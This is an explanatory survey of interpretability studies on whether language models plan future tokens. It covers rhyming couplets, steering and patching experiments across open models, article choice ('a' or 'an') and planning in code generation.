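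The conclusion about planning is the hardest to justify, because a planning feature could easily have a low Q(w). A feature that steers the model towards a later word has to change the tokens before it. The vowel-sound feature that Kim and Lee altered to switch between "a" and "an" concerns a word two tokens ahead but strongly affects the immediate prediction, so Q(w) would classify it as direct. If features like this produced much of the look-ahead in Gemma 2, the correlation would be negative because the model was taking later words into account.

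As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of the Gemma 2 experiment or a direct reply. The results come from one model, one layer and one autoencoder. The choice of layer matters because later positions don't use the final layer's output, so Q(w) must be zero there whatever the features represent.

The look-ahead matrices were also trained on a broad sample of text, in which most tokens need no planning. If 50 of the 14,565 features represented words the model was planning to use, they would make up 0.3% of the total and hardly affect the correlation. Training a matrix to do well on average does little to align it with a feature that is useful only at the end of a line of verse. The experiment describes the usual source of look-ahead in ordinary text, but it can't rule out planning in rhymed poetry, where a model has to fit a whole line to its last word.

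## Causal tests of planning: rhymes and answers

If a model plans a line of verse around its rhyme, a different rhyme should lead it to choose different words earlier in the line. Researchers can test this by changing the model's representation of the rhyme before it writes the line.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning. First, the model must have an internal representation of a later token that causes it to write that token (forward planning). Second, the same representation must cause the model to write words that prepare for the token (backward planning).

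A successful probe doesn't show that a model's representation of a future word causes the model to write that word, or that it affects the words in between. If a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict many of the numbers to come, but continuing the series takes no planning. Evidence of the first effect, forward planning, doesn't establish the second, since a trace of "Paris" at "France" may cause the model to write "Paris" later without affecting the words in between.

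Hanna and Ameisen also found a case where a probe succeeded and the causal test mostly failed. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced an animal. In Llama-3-8B, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well, scoring 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1 in nearly every layer. They then replaced each model's state at that token, in all layers, with its state from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the other animal appeared in less than 10% of cases. There was also little to plan, since a phrase like "a small, curious" fits many animals.

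### Why researchers use rhyming couplets

In a rhyming couplet, the last word of the first line determines the sound that must end the second. A model can write most of the second line freely, then look back at the first line's last word and pick a rhyme that fits. Or it can choose a rhyme early and write towards it.

The line break is a good place to look for a plan because the coming rhyme matters little for the next word. In the couplets that Ma and Rui used, the rhyme came about eight tokens after the break on average, so a model that works out the rhyme at the break benefits mainly at the end of the line. With "a" and "an", by contrast, the planned word directly affects the next token.

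The studies intervene in three ways. Suppression weakens or removes a feature that the model has activated by itself. Steering adds a vector to the state *r* at one position, usually the difference between the average states for two kinds of text. Patching replaces the state with one that the model produced on another prompt, $r'$:

$$\text{steering: } r\to r+m\,(\bar r_{\text{target}}-\bar r_{\text{original}})\qquad\qquad\text{patching: } r\to r'$$

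where *m* sets the strength.

### "Rabbit" and "habit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers at Anthropic began this line of work in 2025 with an experiment on the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers looked for features with a transcoder, a network that imitates a model's feedforward layers using a set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit". The final word and the words leading up to it changed, so this example meets both conditions for planning.

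When features for "rabbit" or "green" were injected into 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, this kind of steering worked only at the newline.

Suppressing "rabbit" shows that the model was using a goal of its own, while injecting "green", which rhymed with nothing in those poems, shows that the model will also write towards a goal that researchers insert. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

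### Steering 23 open models

Few outsiders could check these results, because Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model and transcoders take a lot of compute to train. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) therefore developed a simpler test in *What's the Plan?* and ran it on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

They chose ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight" or "-ing", and collected 105 first lines for each. They used 85 of these to compute the average states and the other 20 for testing. They added the vector with a steering strength of 1.5 at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the newline after it, and sampled 50 versions of the second line for each test prompt.

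Steering at the last word worked in every model. In all but two, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering. The two exceptions were small models that rhymed poorly even without steering.

To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues took the second line of each couplet, removed its final word, and had the model fill it in without seeing the first line. One model had written "And stood for years, enduring every trick" to rhyme with "brick". If the words before "trick" lead up to it, the model should choose an "-ick" word more often than chance even when it can't see "brick". All 23 models chose words from the original rhyme family more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme family about as strongly as the original lines had led to the old one. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal and already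 present in models with one billion parameters.

The effects on the intermediate words are real, but some may come from the poem's topic rather than from a planned rhyme. A line that ends in "night" is more likely to be about darkness than one that ends in "king". The next line may then be about darkness too, and a model could complete it with "night" or "light" without planning a rhyme. The steering vector could also encode some of this topic. Averaging over many words in each rhyme family reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it.

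Successful steering at the last word also doesn't show that the model has already worked out anything about the second line. The vector for turning "-ick" into "-ight" changes the representation of "brick" available to every later position, almost as if the prompt had contained another word. A model that improvises will use the altered representation when it reaches the rhyme, and will produce the new sound.

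Steering at the newline is more informative, because the newline has no sound. Steering there had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced part of the effect to two attention heads that read from the first line's last word and the newline throughout the second line. They ran the model without steering but replaced these heads' outputs with those from a steered run. In four couplets, this recovered 59 to 93% of the steering's effect on the choice between two continuations.

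Even these models seem to plan for a sound more than for a specific word. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer between the rhyming words "night" and "light", they changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. Claude 3.5 Haiku has separate features for "rabbit" and "habit", so its planning may be more specific.

### Patching at the line break

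Ma and Rui used patching to find where models store the rhyme they use. Their pairs of prompts differed only in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear" or "grief" and "pain". The words in each pair mean almost the same thing but sound different, so the topic can't explain a change of rhyme. Ma and Rui ran the model on the "fright" prompt, replaced its state at one position with the state from the "fear" prompt, and checked whether the second line rhymed with "fear".

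The table shows how often the rhyme changed when they replaced the states in all layers at once.

| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Of the 14 models, only Gemma-3-27B produced rhymes that followed the newline state. No other model exceeded 7%. In Gemma-3-12B, probes could read the coming rhyme better at the newline than at the next token, yet replacing the newline state had no effect on the rhyme.

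In Gemma-3-27B, patching the state at the last word one layer at a time usually changed the rhyme in early layers. Around layer 30 this stopped working and patching at the newline began to work, reaching 63% success at layer 33. By then the state at the newline already carried the rhyme information, so patching the last word came too late. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B showed no such shift from the last word to the newline.

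Ma and Rui found that five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry the rhyme information from the last word to the newline. At the newline, three of these heads direct at least 95% of their attention to the last word. Replacing any single head's output had no effect. To measure the last word's influence through the five heads alone, Ma and Rui changed only the last word's state, recorded what the heads then wrote at the newline, and inserted those outputs into an otherwise normal run. This changed the rhyme 57% of the time, which is 90% of the rate achieved by replacing the newline's whole state at the best layer. Using random sets of heads instead had no effect.

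The experiment used only five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each, so the 63% figure is quite uncertain, with a confidence interval of 48 to 78%. That is precise enough to separate Gemma-3-27B from the other models, but not to show whether the same five heads carry every kind of rhyme.

Ma and Rui also scored only the rhyme at the end of the line, so their patching tests forward planning but not backward planning. Their near-synonyms would suit the test that Maar and colleagues used. If lines steered from "fright" to "fear" led up to the new sound even without the first line, the topic would be a much less likely explanation.

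### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Maar and colleagues found planning in all 23 models, while Ma and Rui found a stored rhyme at the newline in only one of 14. Differences in method could explain part of this gap. Steering shows that a model can respond to an added signal, but a strong vector may push the state further than ordinary text would. Patching is a better test of whether the model relies on its own representation, because it replaces that representation with one the model produced naturally.

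But Ma and Rui got the same result when they used steering to repeat their comparison of the largest models. Steering at the newline changed the rhyme in Gemma-3-27B 85 to 95% of the time across layers 30 to 40, but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. The disagreement is therefore mostly about position, since both studies found that altering the last word's state changes the rhyme in most models and that altering the newline's state rarely does.

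A model that can attend to the last word of the first line doesn't need to store a plan at the newline. At each point in the second line, it can attend to "fright", compute which rhymes are possible, and raise the probability of words that lead to one of them. Recomputing the target rhyme at every step could produce the backward planning that Maar and colleagues report.

Ma and Rui acknowledge that patching can't show whether Gemma-3-27B normally uses the rhyme information at the newline or does so only when researchers insert a conflicting rhyme. Maar and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence by blocking attention to the last word, the newline, or both, presumably while still letting the newline attend to the last word. The model rhymed poorly when both were blocked. It still rhymed and planned well when only one was blocked, though the second lines led up to their rhymes most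 strongly when neither was.

Gemma-3-27B can therefore use the rhyme information stored at the newline, but it can also rhyme without it. When the two positions hold different rhymes, the model's output usually matches the one at the newline (67% in the table).

### How Qwen3 models find their rhymes

Hanna and Ameisen traced the process in more detail in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using transcoders to find which features led to the final word of a couplet. In the larger models, features for the sound of the first line's last word were active at the end of that line, but the models wrote most of the second line with little planning. Near the end of the second line, other features represented that the line was about to finish. These features directed attention back to the first line, and the models took the rhyme from there.

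Their interventions support this account. When they strengthened the near-end-of-line features early in the second line, all but the smallest model produced a rhyme more than two tokens too soon. When they suppressed the features that mark the end of the first line, the models rhymed fewer than 20% of the couplets they had previously rhymed correctly.

The researchers then tested for backward planning. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for the original rhyme, strengthened those for another, and let the model write. In the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, the new rhyme appeared up to about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. Next, they gave the steered model two versions of the second line without its final word, one written for the new rhyme and one for the old. If the model had prepared for the new rhyme, it should have produced that rhyme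 more often after the version written for it. It produced the new rhyme about equally often after both.

Maar and colleagues did find backward planning in Qwen3 models, which seems to contradict this result, but their test could detect planning too weak for Hanna and Ameisen's test to pick up. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and tested whether the rest of the couplet made the rhyme more likely than chance. Hanna and Ameisen left the steering on, so the model could still find the new rhyme at the last moment, and tested whether a line written for that rhyme gave the model any further help. Differences in steering may also have contributed, since Hanna and Ameisen's automatic search missed many of the rhyme features.

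They did find hints of planning over shorter distances. Some features promoted a particular word before the model reached it, such as "night" just before the model wrote "in the night". Strengthening such features in ordinary prose sometimes made the models write a whole phrase that led to the word, and larger models did this more often. But these features appeared in only a small minority of couplets, and the results depended heavily on steering strength.

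### Answers that determine an earlier word

Planning is easier to demonstrate when the planned word determines the one just before it. A model that plans to write "accountant" after "Someone who handles financial records is" should first write "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested 458 such descriptions of jobs and objects. The two smallest Qwen3 models always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required "an".

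In the larger models, features for the planned word were active before the article. Switching them off made "an" less likely where the model had predicted it correctly, and strengthening them fivefold made "an" much more likely where the model had got it wrong. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a", probably because the models predict "a" by default.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" feature promotes the token "an" directly, which would hardly count as planning. When they strengthened the feature while holding all other features fixed, the effect was much weaker, so the planned word must work largely through other features that select the article.

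A counting task tests whether a model that can work out an answer also uses it to choose the words that come before it. If four of five dogs go away, the model should write "there is 1". Small models often wrote "there are 1", so they could work out the number but didn't use it to choose the verb.

Maar and colleagues found similar effects in question answering. They used questions whose answers took different articles, such as "an eye" and "a heart", and steered the models at the end of the question. In all 23 models, steering towards "heart" made "a" more common and "an" less common. When a question strongly suggested one answer, though, steering produced the other noun much less often than a question designed to elicit that noun did.

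Maar and colleagues' counting experiment with Gemma3 27B is harder to interpret. On questions with the answer 1, steering towards 3 changed the verb to "are" 52.8% of the time but never changed the number, so the vector apparently affected the verb without replacing the planned answer. On questions with the answer 3, steering towards 1 produced "is" 9.4% of the time and "1" 9.0% of the time. For one question the figures were 93% and 58%. Each answer had only ten test questions, so if this was one of them, it accounts for nearly all the changed verbs. When they wrote "is" into the prompt, the model never answered "1", so the change in the number can't have come from the verb alone.

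### Planning and improvisation in the same model

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, tried to distinguish planning from improvisation automatically. In their test, a feature counts as a plan if its direction promotes a later token and if suppressing it changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and removes the later token from the output.

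Given the carrot couplet, Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but no feature met the criteria for planning. The features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step, so Gemma-2-2B improvised the rhyme, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned on the same task.

Nainani and colleagues also tested 60 short programming problems that the model could solve. They classified 13 solutions as planning and 11 as improvisation, and the other 36 fitted neither category clearly. In one problem, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. As it wrote the comma after the list's name, a feature was already promoting the "1" that the model would need several tokens later to select that element. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket and never wrote the "1".

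But another of their examples suggests that the criteria are too loose. They trace the plan for a "2" in the formula for tetrahedral numbers back to the word "find" in the instructions. The model hasn't yet processed the description of what to find, so the feature there can't be a plan for this formula, even though suppressing it changes the program. Strong suppression can disrupt a computation in many ways, and because "2" is common in code, a feature that promotes it may have other uses.

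Before Google trained it to follow instructions, the model solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. Nainani and colleagues found signs of planning at that stage too, sometimes towards a wrong answer. They conclude that instruction tuning refines planning instead of creating it. Maar and colleagues also found higher planning scores after instruction tuning. The planning problems may simply have been harder than the improvisation problems, since the comparison included only problems the tuned model had solved.

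### What could have taught a model to plan

None of these studies measured a training signal, so any explanation of why the models learned to plan is an inference. The immediate loss is enough to explain the planning in "an accountant", as it was for the articles that Kim and Lee studied.

Backward planning in verse also lowers immediate losses. The training text contains lines that poets wrote towards a rhyme, so a model that can guess the rhyme will be slightly better at predicting the words before it. The immediate loss explains less well why Gemma-3-27B stores the rhyme at the newline, because the rhyme helps little in predicting the first word of the next line. It helps more with the later words, especially the last, and the losses on those words can train the newline's state through attention. This makes the stored rhyme a strong candidate for pre-caching.

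The rhyme feature is still only a candidate for pre-caching. Knowing the rhyme may help a little in predicting the first word of the next line, and the feature could have begun that way before losses on later words strengthened it. Circuit sharing is another possibility. Heads that copy the last word of a line to the following newline may have developed because that word helps predict what comes next in lists, tables or code, and they would then copy it in poems as well.

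Planning seems to increase with model size, as the myopia gap did in the Pythia models, but this doesn't show that the same features cause both. The negative correlation in Gemma 2, which was measured on ordinary text, also isn't evidence against pre-caching in Gemma-3-27B.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning appears only in larger models because it's hard to learn and teacher forcing puts little pressure on models to learn it. They expect more pressure when a model trains on its own output, because a wrong article then makes the right noun harder to produce.

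Models that attend back to the rhyme word may also depend on pre-caching. In Qwen3, the features for the sound of "stayed" are active at the end of the first line. The sound helps little in predicting the comma or newline that follows, but the model needs it later to produce a rhyme. The loss on rhyming words may have led the model to compute the sound in advance during training, even if it plans nothing else.

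To test whether storing a rhyme at the newline depends on gradients from later losses, one could train the same model on verse with and without the off-diagonal gradient, then patch the newline activations in both. If the myopic model, trained without that gradient, still used a rhyme stored there, later losses wouldn't be necessary for the behavior. The experiment would probably need a model larger than Gemma-3-12B, which showed no sign of using a stored rhyme, and a myopic training run at 27 billion parameters would be very expensive.
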